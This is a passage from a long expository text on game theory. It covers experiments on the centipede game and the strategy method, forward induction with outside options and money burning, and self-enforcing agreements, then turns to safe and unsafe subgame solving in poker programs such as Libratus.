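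Players therefore can't be passing mainly because they are unable to reason backwards. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the centipede game is a poor test of that ability, because a player may pass out of generosity or because he expects generosity or mistakes from his opponent. Their result remains hard to reconcile with that of Palacios-Huerta and Volij, since both studies used strong chess players. Rampal's experiments partly reconcile the two by showing that experts adjust to an opponent's skill when generosity can't explain their choices.

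Passing also seems to have been a good decision. The sums in Levitt and colleagues' game start at 4 and 1 dollars and end at 256 and 64. They follow the same proportions as McKelvey and Palfrey's, so the 1/7 threshold applies. The players who had solved the race passed nearly 84 per cent of the time, and those with no skill at it passed almost as often. These rates are averages over all the moves, and players may have passed less often near the end. Even so, a second mover who responded to a pass by taking at once, as backward induction recommends, would on average have earned less than by passing.

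### Planning in advance and playing live

A second mover can plan his answer to a pass beforehand or wait until he sees one. The two approaches are equivalent for a player who never errs, as long as he gives the pass a positive probability. Experimenters rely on this equivalence when they use the strategy method, which Selten pioneered in 1967. They ask people for a complete plan before play, so they learn what each person would have done at moves the game never reached.

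*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 192 people at two Californian universities. Everyone played six centipede games, each with six moves, by three methods. Passing raised both shares by a fixed amount in two of the games, doubled them in another two, and in the last two left the total unchanged but made the split more unequal. An end point of 1 means that the first mover took at once, and 7 means that nobody took.

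| Method | What a player decides | Mean end point |
|---|---|---|
| Live play | Take or pass, when his turn comes | 3.859 |
| Full plan | Take or pass at each of his three turns, including turns his own plan rules out (8 plans) | 3.861 |
| Shortened plan | At which turn to take, or never (4 plans) | 4.002 |

Standard theory predicts that the first mover takes immediately under all three methods. Games with shortened plans ended significantly later than the others, while live play and full plans had almost the same average ending point. If seeing a pass changed people's minds in ways they couldn't foresee, live play and full plans should have produced different results, but they did not differ significantly in five of the six games. In the other, one of the games with a constant total, live play ended earlier.

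The gap between shortened plans and live play was about one seventh of a move, while single games differed from the average by about two moves. Game by game, shortened plans ended significantly later than live play only in the two games with a constant total, and significantly later than full plans only in one of the games where shares rose by a fixed amount.

Hu and colleagues use Lin and Palfrey's dynamic cognitive hierarchy model to explain why the form of the question matters. Level-0 players choose at random. Players at each higher level assume everyone else is at a lower level and correctly estimate the relative proportions of those levels. They update their beliefs as play goes on and choose their best reply.

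A level-0 player, who chooses at random, takes at his first turn with probability 1/2 in live play. The probability is also 1/2 with full plans, because four of the eight plans take at the first turn. With shortened plans it is only 1/4, because one of the four plans does so. Level-0 players therefore pass for longer when they choose from the shortened list. Level-1 players then expect to gain more by waiting, which affects every level above them.

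Hu and colleagues fitted the model to a pilot with 16 people and used it to choose two sets of payoffs for each type of game, one for which it predicted a large gap between shortened plans and live play and one for which it predicted a small gap. The model predicted the direction correctly, since shortened plans never ended significantly earlier than the other methods, but it was wrong about the sizes. The average gap between shortened plans and live play was 0.118 of a move in the games where the model predicted a large gap and 0.167 in those where it predicted a small one.

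They then added quantal response, the assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. How often people make such errors depends on when they decide. In McKelvey and Palfrey's game, a second mover who passes at move 4 gives up $1.60. If he plans in advance and thinks only one game in twenty will get that far, the same mistake costs him 8 cents on average, so he has less reason to avoid it. The less likely a move is to be reached, the more careless an advance plan for it may be. Players who expect others to plan carelessly have more reason to pass.

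The combined model fitted the choices significantly better than the cognitive hierarchy alone. It also fitted better than quantal response alone, except with full plans, where the two did about equally well. When fitted to the pilot data, the combined model predicted larger gaps in two games, and the main experiment confirmed this. But Hu and colleagues made this calculation after seeing the original model fail, so it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been.

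The order of play also limits the comparison with live play. Live play reveals results, so the experimenters always put it last to avoid giving feedback earlier. By then, participants had already considered each game twice. Practice may have led them to take earlier, although the full plans, made before live play, had the same average end point.

Live play also reveals less, because the experimenters learn nothing about the second mover's plan if the first mover takes at once. They could identify a player's shortened plan in only 730 of 1,152 cases (63 per cent). To compare all three methods, they had to work out where each game would have ended if the same people had been paired as in live play and had followed their submitted plans. Two methods can give the same average end point even if individuals choose differently under each.

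García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík gave separate groups four different centipede games, and in three of them live play ended earlier than play with submitted plans. The fourth showed no difference, as the cognitive hierarchy predicts. Kawagoe and Takizawa found no difference, but their subjects played the same game by one method immediately after the other, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the subjects repeated their choices.

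Outside centipede games, Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness surveyed 29 experimental comparisons of the strategy method with live play. Sixteen found no difference, four found one and nine had mixed results. The survey covers many kinds of game and both full and shortened plans, so we can't tell from these totals which features of a game make advance plans unreliable. The sixteen comparisons that found no difference also don't establish that the methods are equivalent, since a small study can easily miss a gap as narrow as the one Hu and colleagues needed 192 people to detect.

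## Giving up a sure payoff before a coordination game

In the centipede game, the payoffs don't reveal why the first mover passed. In some games they leave only one sensible reason for a surprising move. Suppose Ann can take a sure payoff of 2, which also gives Bob 2, or enter a game in which the two of them choose B or S at the same time. Both want to match, but Ann prefers to match on B and Bob on S. Her payoff comes first:

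| | Bob plays B | Bob plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann plays S** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Game theorists call this table the battle of the sexes and call Ann's sure payoff an outside option. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001) analyse the game with these payoffs in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*.

The game after entry is a subgame with three equilibria. Both play B, both play S, or Ann plays B with probability 3/4 and Bob with probability 1/4. Ann gets 3 in the first equilibrium and 1 in the second, and each player gets 0.75 on average in the third. Under backward induction, she therefore enters only if both would then play B.

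The equilibrium in which Ann stays out because both players would otherwise choose S is therefore subgame perfect. Bob's plan to play S is more credible than the incumbent's threat to fight an entrant, because S is his best choice if Ann plays S too. But the calculation treats the second-stage game as if Ann and Bob had started there, and leaves out the sure payoff Ann gave up to reach it.

### What entering reveals

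If Ann enters and plays S, she gets at most 1, so staying out is better whatever Bob does. If she enters and plays B, she gets 3 when Bob also plays B, so entering is worthwhile if she thinks the chance he does is above two thirds. Entering therefore makes sense only if she means to play B. Bob had planned to play S, but once he sees her enter, he should expect B and switch, which gives him 1 instead of 0. Ann can foresee this, so she enters.

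This is forward induction, which means interpreting an unexpected move as a deliberate step in a sensible plan. Bob doesn't have to be certain of this interpretation. He gets 1 from playing B if Ann plays B, and 3 from playing S if she plays S, so he should switch to B if he thinks the chance that she plays B is above three quarters.

Bob is worse off because he is willing to revise his plan. If Ann were sure he would stick to S, she would stay out and he would get 2. Because she knows he will revise, she enters and he gets 1.

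### Dominance, redrawn trees and van Damme's definition

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, asked which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing and listed three conditions that seemed necessary: backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance.

Under iterated dominance, a solution should survive the removal of plans that do worse than some other plan, then of plans that become dominated once those are gone, and so on. In Ann's game, "enter and play S" is removed first because staying out always gives her more. Bob's S is removed next because B then gives him as much as S if Ann stays out and more if she enters. Ann then compares 2 from staying out with 3 from entering and playing B.

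Invariance means that the solution should depend only on the available plans and their payoffs, however the tree is drawn. This goes against Selten's view that the order of moves matters. Suppose that after entering, Ann can also press a button that cancels her entry and pays both players 2 with probability 3/4, and otherwise plays B for her. She could get the same result by rolling a die at the start, so under invariance adding the button should not change the solution. But pressing it pays her 2.25 on average if Bob plays B and 1.5 if he plays S, so she would never play S, which pays 0 or 1. Bob now does better with B whether Ann plays B or presses the button (1 against 0, or 1.75 against 1.5). The subgame's only equilibrium is now for both to play B, so by ordinary backward induction Ann should enter.

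*On Forward Induction* generalizes this by proving that, in two-player games where nobody forgets anything, invariance and a demanding form of backward induction together imply forward induction, as John Hillas and Elon Kohlberg had conjectured. Someone who accepts backward induction and still thinks Ann might stay out has to explain why a redundant button should change how people play.

Eric van Damme's definition compares equilibria instead of single plans. *Forward induction and entry deterrence* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2007) quotes it as saying that if exactly one equilibrium of the game after entry pays a player more than her outside option, the only plausible outcome is that she enters and they play that equilibrium. Only the equilibrium that pays Ann 3 beats her sure payoff of 2, so the definition selects B. If her sure payoff were 0.9, two equilibria would pay her more and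 the definition would select nothing. Brandts and colleagues call this notion stronger than the argument from dominated plans. It assumes that Ann expects some equilibrium to follow, while the dominance argument assumes only that she avoids a plan that always pays less than staying out.

### Burning money

Ann may not even need an outside option. Ben-Porath and Dekel, in *Signaling future actions and the potential for sacrifice* (1992), consider a battle of the sexes that pays 5, 1 if both play B and 1, 5 if both play S. Before play, Ann can burn 2 units of her own money in front of Bob. The argument has four steps:

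1. If Ann burns the money and plays S, she ends up with −1 at best. She would get at least 0 by playing S without burning anything. Burning therefore makes sense only if she means to play B.
2. Bob sees this and plays B after a burning, so Ann can count on 5 − 2 = 3 by burning.
3. If she doesn't burn the money and plays S, she gets at most 1. So keeping the money also makes sense only if she means to play B.
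4. Bob therefore plays B in either case, and Ann keeps her money and gets 5.

The same steps work for any sum between 1 and 4. Ann gets her favourite outcome without burning any money, because she could have burned some. If both players can burn money, Bob can answer her signal with one of his own, and Ben-Porath and Dekel find that this makes her attempt to get that outcome vulnerable.

Step 3 is the hardest to believe. Bob has to infer Ann's intention from her not burning money, but she would also not burn money if the idea had never occurred to her. With these payoffs, he should play B only if he is more than five-sixths sure that she will play B.

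### Strong belief in rationality

According to Battigalli and Siniscalchi, the argument requires Bob to hold a strong belief. A player strongly believes a claim if he believes it at the start and keeps believing it until he observes something that contradicts it.

Suppose Bob begins the original game believing that Ann is rational and that she expects him to play S. Together, these beliefs imply that she will stay out. When she enters, he has to drop at least one of them, but he could keep either one. A rational Ann would enter if she expected him to play B, and an irrational Ann might enter even though she expected S. If Bob stops believing that she is rational, he can still plan to play S.

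Ann can stay out because she expects S to follow, even if both players are rational, each is sure at the start that the other is, and so on. But this requires Bob to stop believing that Ann is rational as soon as she enters, although entering can be rational. If he strongly believes that she is rational, he has to conclude from her entry that she expected B, so he plays B. If she is sure of all this at the start, she enters.

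The conclusion depends on which beliefs Bob thinks Ann could hold. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) describes a society with a "lady's choice" convention, in which everyone is sure that a woman in such a game will play for her own favourite outcome, and everyone knows that everyone is sure. The man has the outside option in that version, so the matching convention in Ann's game would favour Bob. Ann would be certain that he would play S, and he would know she was certain. She could then hold no belief that made entering worthwhile. If she entered anyway, Bob would have to conclude that she was irrational, and he may well expect her to play S. Staying out is then consistent with forward induction.

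A wider range of conceivable beliefs can rule out an outcome that a narrower range allows. Catonini (2018), in *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning*, notes that the predictions with and without restrictions on beliefs may not overlap at all. Whether Bob should revise his plan depends on whether he can imagine that Ann expected him to play B, and the payoffs don't determine that.

### Entry by mistake

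Bob could also interpret Ann's entry as a mistake. Selten's model of independent trembles supports this interpretation. If she meant to stay out and still expects S, he should play S. He should switch to B only if a deliberate entry is more than three times as likely as a mistaken entry followed by S. If 1% of players in Ann's position enter by mistake, more than 3% would have to enter on purpose for Bob to switch.

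But Ann need not play S after entering by accident. The 2 is gone, and she does best to play whatever she thinks Bob will play, so she should play B if she expects him to take her entry as deliberate. Either reading can therefore be self-confirming if both players adopt it. Catonini (2019), in *Self-enforcing agreements and forward induction reasoning*, prefers reading entry as deliberate, because people seldom make important economic decisions by mistake. On this view, a player who leaves the expected path probably doubted something that the others took for granted.

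### Agreements made before play

She may have doubted an agreement between the players. Catonini studies agreements that nobody can enforce and that affect play only through the players' beliefs. An agreement is credible if the players can still believe in it after reasoning about each other's rationality and each other's trust in the agreement. It is self-enforcing if they are then sure to keep it.

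Suppose Ann and Bob agree that she will stay out and that he would play S if she entered. If she then enters, Bob can't believe both that she is rational and that she trusted the agreement. Catonini assumes he keeps believing she is rational, since the agreement was only talk. He then plays B, so the agreement is not credible. If he gave priority to the agreement instead, he could still play S.

In other games the same reasoning gives a player grounds to stick to a plan. In one of Catonini's examples, Ann and Bob first choose at the same time whether to cooperate. They get 3 each if both do, 2 each if neither does, and nothing if only Bob does. If only Ann does, they go on to this table:

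| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays U** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann plays D** | 0, 6 | 3, 5 |

In the table's only equilibrium, both players randomise evenly, and on average Ann gets 1.5 and Bob gets 3.5. Bob would therefore rather defect than cooperate for 3. Ann expects this and prefers 2 to 1.5, so neither cooperates in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Now suppose they agree to cooperate, and Ann adds that she will play U if Bob defects. If he believes her, defecting brings him at most 2. If he defects anyway, she can suppose that he is rational but didn't believe her and hopes to get 6 by playing L against D. Her best reply to L is U, so she has good reason to do what she said. The agreement is self-enforcing and gives them 3 each, although it is not subgame perfect. Catonini proves that with two players, an outcome can come from a self-enforcing agreement exactly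 when it results from a Nash equilibrium in which each player would lose by leaving the path and the plans survive repeated forward-induction reasoning.

The best response to a broken agreement can depend on why the other player seems to have broken it. Suppose that two people share a task over two periods. In each period, both get 2 if both work and nothing if neither does. If only one works, the worker gets 1 and the other gets 3. They agree that Bob will work in the first period and Ann in the second, so Ann expects 3 + 1 = 4. Instead, she also works in the first period and gets 2. If Bob thinks she trusted him to work, he can infer that she plans to do nothing in the second period, since she can gain only by getting 3 then. He should therefore work, for 1 instead of 0, and Ann ends up with 2 + 3 = 5. The agreement fails because she can foresee this. But if Bob thinks she doubted that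 he would work, her own work was a sensible precaution and reveals little about what she will do next, so he can keep to the agreement and not work in the second period.

The same reasoning applies to the punishment that both players would rather cancel. In the game with actions L, M and R, a cheater who gets 5 in the first round needs at least 2 in the second to match the 7 she would get by following the plan. Against a sensible opponent, only R can give her that much. A victim who thinks she expected him to play M in the first round should therefore expect her to play R in the second, and so play R himself. The punishment then collapses without either player proposing to cancel it.

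### When forward and backward induction agree

In Ann's game, forward induction only chooses among the subgame-perfect equilibria. It can contradict backward induction more directly, as in an example by Reny that Battigalli and Siniscalchi discuss. Ann and Bob take turns to stop or continue:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 2 |
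| Ann stops at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

Under backward induction, Bob would stop at move 4, so Ann would stop at move 3, so Bob would stop at move 2, and so Ann stops at move 1. Under forward induction, Bob reasons that if Ann gives up 3 by continuing at move 1, only the payoff of 4 at the end could make that worthwhile, so she must plan to continue at move 3 too. Bob should then continue at move 2 and stop at move 4, which gives him 3 instead of 2.

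The two methods prescribe opposite replies for Bob at move 2, but the game ends at move 1 under both, because neither reply would bring Ann as much as 3. The two methods always lead to the same outcome if players move one at a time, see every earlier move, and are never indifferent between two endings. According to Catonini (2017), an earlier version of Catonini's paper on agreements, Battigalli proved this, and Heifetz and Perea, and Chen and Micali, later proved it too. The result doesn't cover simultaneous choices, like those in Ann's game with Bob.

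In the centipede game, forward induction has the first mover take at once, as backward induction does. If she passes, the second mover in Battigalli and Siniscalchi's account looks for the most sophisticated reasoning that could explain her move. He then expects her to take at move 3, so he takes now. They concede that this way of revising beliefs rests on rather strong assumptions.

### Experiments with outside options and advance payments

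In *Forward Induction in the Battle of Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues let one player choose between a sure payoff and playing a battle of the sexes game. The option changed how people played, but the researchers found only limited support for forward induction. The option also singled out the player who had it, which gave both players an obvious outcome to coordinate on.

Brandts and colleagues describe a comparison that makes this plausible. In one treatment, as in Ann's game, the certain payoff was high enough that only one action made sense for a player who gave it up. In another, it was too low for that, as if Ann had given up only 0.5. Giving it up was then not evidence of which action the player intended, but play changed in the same way.

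The other experiments they review give mixed support for forward induction. Van Huyck and colleagues auctioned the right to play a coordination game. The price was high enough for forward induction to point to the best equilibrium, and the players chose it. Brandts and Holt found support in a very simple game but not in two more demanding ones. In Balkenborg's game, forward and backward induction lead to different outcomes, and fewer than 20 per cent of the results matched forward induction.

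In Brandts and colleagues' experiment, 108 students in Barcelona played 25 periods, with new random partners and roles each time. Two firms decided at the same time whether to compete in a market. A firm earned 120 if it competed alone, 60 if it stayed out, and nothing if both competed. A firm could also pay half of its investment cost in advance, but it then earned only 30 if it stayed out. Paying in advance therefore made sense only for a firm that meant to compete.

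In one version, which resembles Dixit's capacity model, only the incumbent could pay in advance. In the other, based on a model by Bagwell and Ramey, the entrant could also pay after seeing the incumbent's choice. Under forward induction, the entrant wins the market in this second version. The incumbent might have paid because it wrongly expected the entrant not to, but the entrant already knows what the incumbent did, so it would pay only if it planned to compete.

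| | Only the incumbent can pay in advance | Both can, incumbent first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that forward induction favours | Incumbent | Entrant |
| Incumbent had the market alone | 69% | 45% |
| Entrant had the market alone | 8% | 15% |

Incumbents responded to the signal, but too weakly. In the second version, they competed 72 per cent of the time when neither firm had paid in advance and 51 per cent of the time when only the entrant had. When only the entrant had paid, it went on to compete 87 per cent of the time, so an incumbent who competed could expect a payoff of about 15, compared with 60 for staying out.

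Forward induction first rules out dominated plans, and only about 8 per cent of entrants' plans were dominated. It then requires incumbents to rely on entrants avoiding such plans, but nearly half of the incumbents' plans were to compete whatever the entrant had done. As a result, entrants who paid in advance when the incumbent had not, and then competed, averaged 59, about the same as the 60 they could get by staying out. Brandts and colleagues think that many players shared the belief that whoever moves first should get the market, and that experience did not change it.

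Brandts and colleagues used the strategy method, and they suspect that an imagined payment is a weaker signal than one a player has seen. The experiment may therefore understate how much people revise their plans.

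## Hidden information: a coin game and poker programs

Bob revised his plan because he could work out why Ann had entered. When two players have opposite interests, each gains if the other's inferences are wrong, so revising a plan based on such an inference can make the plan worse. Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this with a game called Coin Toss in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017).

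A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. She can sell the coin, which is worth 0.5 to her on heads and −0.5 on tails, or she can play. If she plays, player 2 guesses how the coin landed. She loses 1 if he is right and wins 1 if he is wrong. He can also forfeit, which gives her 1 for certain, so he should never do it. The game is zero-sum, so player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins.

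Suppose he guesses heads with probability h and tails with probability t. If she plays, she averages 1 − 2h when the coin is heads and 1 − 2t when it is tails. His best plan is to guess heads with probability 1/4 and tails with probability 3/4. Playing then earns her 0.5 on average with heads and −0.5 with tails, the same as selling, so she averages 0 whatever she does. He can't hold her below 0, because she can average 0 by always selling.

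His best guess after she plays therefore depends on what she would have got by selling, even though she has given up that option. If the coin sold for 0.5 on tails and −0.5 on heads, his best plan would be to guess heads with probability 3/4 and tails with probability 1/4. One sentence in Brown and Sandholm's paper mistakenly gives these probabilities for the original game, where guessing that way would let player 1 average 0.5.

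### Trusting a belief about the coin

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with no cap on bets, has about 10^161 decision points, too many to solve exactly. For such games, programmers solve a simplified version in advance and use the result as a rough plan, called a blueprint. In Brown and Sandholm's example, player 2's blueprint is to guess heads with probability 1/2, guess tails with probability 1/4 and forfeit with probability 1/4. Player 1 can sell on heads for 0.5 and play on tails for an expected 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, so she averages 0.5 a game.

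The rough plan also includes a forecast of player 1, who plays 3/4 of the time on heads and half the time on tails. Suppose that player 2 sees her play and re-optimises using this forecast. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is

(1/2 × 3/4) ÷ (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 0.6

Guessing heads then wins him 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, more than any other choice, so he always guesses heads. If the forecast is right, he wins 0.1875 a game on average, including the games in which she sells. With the rough plan he would lose 0.0625 a game.

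But player 1 need not follow the forecast. If player 2 always guesses heads, she can sell for 0.5 when the coin lands heads and play for 1 when it lands tails, which averages 0.75. The revision has therefore raised player 2's worst-case loss from 0.5 to 0.75. Game theorists measure this weakness by a plan's exploitability, which is how much more an opponent's best reply would win against it than against an optimal plan. Always guessing heads does better than the optimal plan only if the chance that player 1 has switched to her best reply is below one in five.

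A correct forecast wouldn't remove the problem. In equilibrium, if player 1 plays at all, she does so equally often on heads and tails, so player 2 considers the two equally likely and both guesses are equally good. The planned mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 is still a best reply, as the theorem about best plans implies. But always guessing heads is also a best reply, and it exposes him to a loss of 0.75.

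Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, make the same point with rock-paper-scissors, written as a two-stage game in which the first player chooses in secret. If she plays each move equally often, every reply has an average payoff of 0. A second player who re-optimises on the belief that she is doing this might settle on always playing rock, and would then lose 1 every time if she switched to paper.

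### Giving the opponent a way out

Researchers call re-optimising against a fixed forecast unsafe solving. Burch and colleagues proposed a safe alternative. The part of Coin Toss after player 1 plays is not a subgame in Selten's sense, because player 2's information set contains two nodes. Poker researchers use the word more widely, for all the positions consistent with what both players have seen, and in that sense it is one. They re-solve it in three steps:

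1. For each coin, work out the most that player 1 could get by playing against the old plan. This is 0 on heads and 0.5 on tails.
2. Set up an artificial game that starts with a fair coin. Player 1 sees the coin and can either enter the subgame or opt out and take the amount from step 1.
3. Solve the artificial game, and use player 2's part of the solution as his new plan.

In the artificial game, player 1 can always take the payment, and player 2 can always keep his old plan, which stops her from getting more. So in any solution, entering never gives her more than the payment. This requires 1 − 2h ≤ 0 and 1 − 2t ≤ 0.5, so player 2 must guess heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time. Always guessing heads is not a solution, because on tails she would enter and get 1 instead of 0.5.

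Burch and colleagues proved that the new plan is no more exploitable in the whole game than the old one. No coin is worth more to player 1 at the start of the subgame than it was under the old plan, so she can't gain by changing how often she reaches the subgame with each coin. The starting probabilities come from chance and player 2's own earlier moves, so he doesn't need to predict hers.

The guarantee is weak, though, because the old plan satisfies both conditions and the method may return it unchanged, including its forfeits. This didn't matter for Burch and colleagues' original purpose, which was to save memory. A program can discard its plan for the later part of a game, store only the opt-out payments and rebuild a plan when it needs one. They calculated that two-player hold'em with limited bets would then need less than 16 gigabytes, compared with over 200 terabytes for a complete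 plan. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes splitting up the game and re-solving safely as core building blocks of many modern search algorithms.

The conditions also rule out player 2's best plan, which is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Under that plan, playing on when the coin lands heads is worth 0.5 to player 1 instead of 0. This doesn't hurt player 2, because player 1 could already get 0.5 by selling, but the artificial game leaves out the option to sell.

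### Max-margin and reach solving

*Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* (Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that looks for the largest improvement instead of accepting any plan that is no worse. For each thing player 1 might know, here heads or tails, the margin is the opt-out payment minus what she can get by entering. The method makes the smallest margin as large as possible. If player 2 never forfeits, the margin is 2h − 1 on heads and 1.5 − 2h on tails. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at h = 5/8. Player 1 then sells on heads for 0.5 and plays on tails for 0.25, averaging 0.375.

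Like re-solving, max-margin never makes a plan more exploitable. It always makes the plan less exploitable if every best reply by player 1 sometimes enters the subgame with a coin that has a positive margin.

Reach solving, which Brown and Sandholm introduced, also takes account of what player 1 gave up to reach the subgame. If the coin is heads and she plays against the old plan, she gets 0 instead of the 0.5 she could have had by selling. They call this difference of 0.5 a gift to player 2 and add it to her opt-out payment on heads. On tails, playing was her better choice, so there is no gift. With a payment of 0.5 for either coin, the margins are equal when he guesses heads half the time, and she then averages 0.25. If player 2 repeated the calculation with this result as the old plan, he would guess heads 3/8 of the time, then 5/16, and so on towards 1/4, halving his exploitability each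 time.

| Player 2's plan after "play" | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Most that player 1 can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough plan | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Re-solving with an opt-out | at least 1/2 | at least 1/4 | the rest | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Max-margin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Reach solving with max-margin, once | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Best plan | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

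Player 2 has to avoid using the same gift twice. Brown and Sandholm describe a version in which, after player 1 plays, a public coin flip leads to one of two identical guessing games. The old plan guesses heads and tails equally often in both. If player 2 re-solved only the first game, he could safely always guess tails there. Player 1 would then get 1 from that game when her coin lands heads, but she would reach it only half the time, so playing would be worth 0.5, the same as selling. If he always guessed tails in the second game too, playing with heads would be worth 1. A player who re-solves whichever game he reaches is in effect re-solving both, so he has to split the gift between them.

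A gift can also disappear. If selling leads to further play that player 2 would also re-solve, the sale might turn out to be worth only 0.25 to player 1. Brown and Sandholm therefore use a lower bound on the gift. With this bound, reach solving guarantees at least as large an improvement as max-margin does.

Poker programs get better results in practice by relaxing the guarantee that the new plan is no more exploitable than the old one. They set the opt-out payments to an estimate of what player 1 would get if both players played well, instead of what she could get against the old plan. In Coin Toss, the correct payments are 0.5 on heads and −0.5 on tails. Player 2 must then guess heads at least 1/4 of the time and tails at least 3/4, so re-solving finds the best plan. He only has to know what that plan would be worth to player 1 on heads and on tails. If he uses max-margin and his estimates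 are wrong by at most Δ, his exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest he could reach by changing his plan only in the subgames. It can still be higher than the old plan's.

A crude model can give good estimates. In one simplified poker game, Brown and Sandholm solved a model only 0.02 per cent of the full game's size. An opponent who replied perfectly could win 112 units against the model's plan for the first player and 21 against its plan for the second. Yet the model's estimate of the game's value to the second player was 35, close to the true 37.

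### Safe and unsafe solving in small poker games

The units in that example are thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a bet that one player must make at the start of each hand. Researchers usually test these methods on simplified poker games because they can calculate exploitability exactly in those games.

Burch and colleagues used Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two betting rounds. They started from a nearly perfect plan, discarded the part for the second round and rebuilt it. With the opt-out, exploitability fell towards zero as they gave the computer more time. With unsafe solving, it levelled off at about 0.08 chips a hand. So unsafe solving made a nearly perfect plan worse, as it can in rock-paper-scissors.

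Burch and colleagues also started from a rough plan with an exploitability of 0.382 chips. Re-solving with an opt-out lowered this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe solving left it at about 0.39. Unsafe solving does slightly better if the opponent behaves as assumed, winning about 0.004 more chips a hand against the original rough plan. Burch and colleagues would consider using it if they had reliable information about the opponent's earlier play.

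Brown and Sandholm tested more methods on larger games. They made the rough plans by sorting about 1.3 million card situations into either 200 or 30,000 groups and treating all the situations in a group alike. The table shows exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Method | Small game, 30,000 groups | Large game, 200 groups | Large game, 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough plan | 9.1 | 283.7 | 41.4 |
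| Unsafe solving | 0.6 | 65.6 | 396.8 |
| Re-solving with an opt-out | 5.4 | 179.6 | 23.1 |
| Max-margin | 4.3 | 134.7 | 19.5 |
| Reach solving with max-margin | 4.1 | 134.0 | 18.8 |
| Re-solving with estimates | 2.4 | 52.6 | 30.1 |
| Reach solving with estimates and an allowance for error | 2.3 | 49.3 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving usually did surprisingly well, and it beat every safe method in the small game. But in the large game with the better rough plan, it made exploitability almost ten times higher. A player can't easily predict which will happen, because measuring exploitability requires working out the opponent's best reply across the whole game.

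### Bets that the plan left out

A simplified game includes only some of the possible bets, so an opponent can make a bet that the plan doesn't cover. The usual solution was to round that bet to the nearest one in the plan, for example by treating $101 as $100.

Brown and Sandholm instead use nested solving, which means solving a new subgame that contains the actual bet and repeating this each time the opponent makes another bet outside the plan. The program can't use Bayes' rule to form a belief about the opponent's cards after such a bet, just as a player can't use it to form a belief after a surprising pass in the centipede game. With an opt-out, the program doesn't need that belief. It assigns each hand the opponent could hold an opt-out payment based on the best she could have done with a bet in the plan, then looks for a reply that gives her no reason to prefer the new bet. Unsafe solving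 can handle a bet outside the plan only by going back to the point before the opponent made it and solving a larger subgame.

To test this, they removed one of three bet sizes from a player's plan but still let the opponent use it. The player's exploitability was 1,465 with the leading rounding method, 150 with nested re-solving, 148 with the unsafe version, and 119 with reach solving and max-margin.

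### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm used nested solving in their poker program Libratus, described in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm 2017). In the first two betting rounds, Libratus mostly followed a detailed plan computed in advance. From the third round on, it used the plan only to estimate what each of the opponent's hands was worth, and solved the rest of the game again after every bet.

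Libratus also took gifts into account. Brown and Sandholm call the two of spades and the seven of hearts the worst starting hand, which a player should fold at once. Earlier safe methods would still have tried to prevent an opponent from gaining with this hand late in the game, which would have weakened their defence against hands she was more likely to hold.

The program used unsafe solving once per hand, when it first reached the third round, because this often works well and requires less advance computation. After that it used safe solving. With a small exception, it didn't try to exploit its opponents' mistakes, since Brown and Sandholm think a player who does so usually becomes exploitable too. Instead, each night it computed replies to bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that its plan covered poorly.

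In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this form of poker. It won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, with a p-value of 0.0002 if the hands are independent. Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, reported that the program won more than $1.8 million in chips in total and beat each player individually.

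The match doesn't show how much of this came from revising the plan during play. Brown and Sandholm's tests against Baby Tartanian8, their own earlier program and the previous champion, are more informative:

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 |
|---|---|
| Rough plan only | −8 ± 15 |
| Rough plan with unlikely actions removed in later rounds | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only bets in Baby Tartanian8's plan | 59 ± 28 |
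| Nested solving as in the match | 63 ± 28 |

With the rough plan alone, Libratus did not beat the older program. Safe revision during play accounts for most of the difference. These results are against a single opponent, so they don't measure how well Libratus would do against someone who knew its weaknesses.

### Choosing among the safe plans

Among the plans that pass the opt-out test in Coin Toss, player 1 can exploit some for 0.25 and others for 0.5. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that such plans are equally good in the artificial game but can differ widely in the full game. Player 1 opts out in the artificial game, so player 2 loses nothing there by planning badly for the case in which she enters, but she may enter often in the full game.

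This is the problem of moves off the path again, and their remedy is a form of tremble. They require player 2's plan to be a best reply when player 1 enters the subgame with a tiny probability even when she would rather opt out. The trembles can depend on the rough plan, so that she enters by mistake more often with hands she would often play under that plan.

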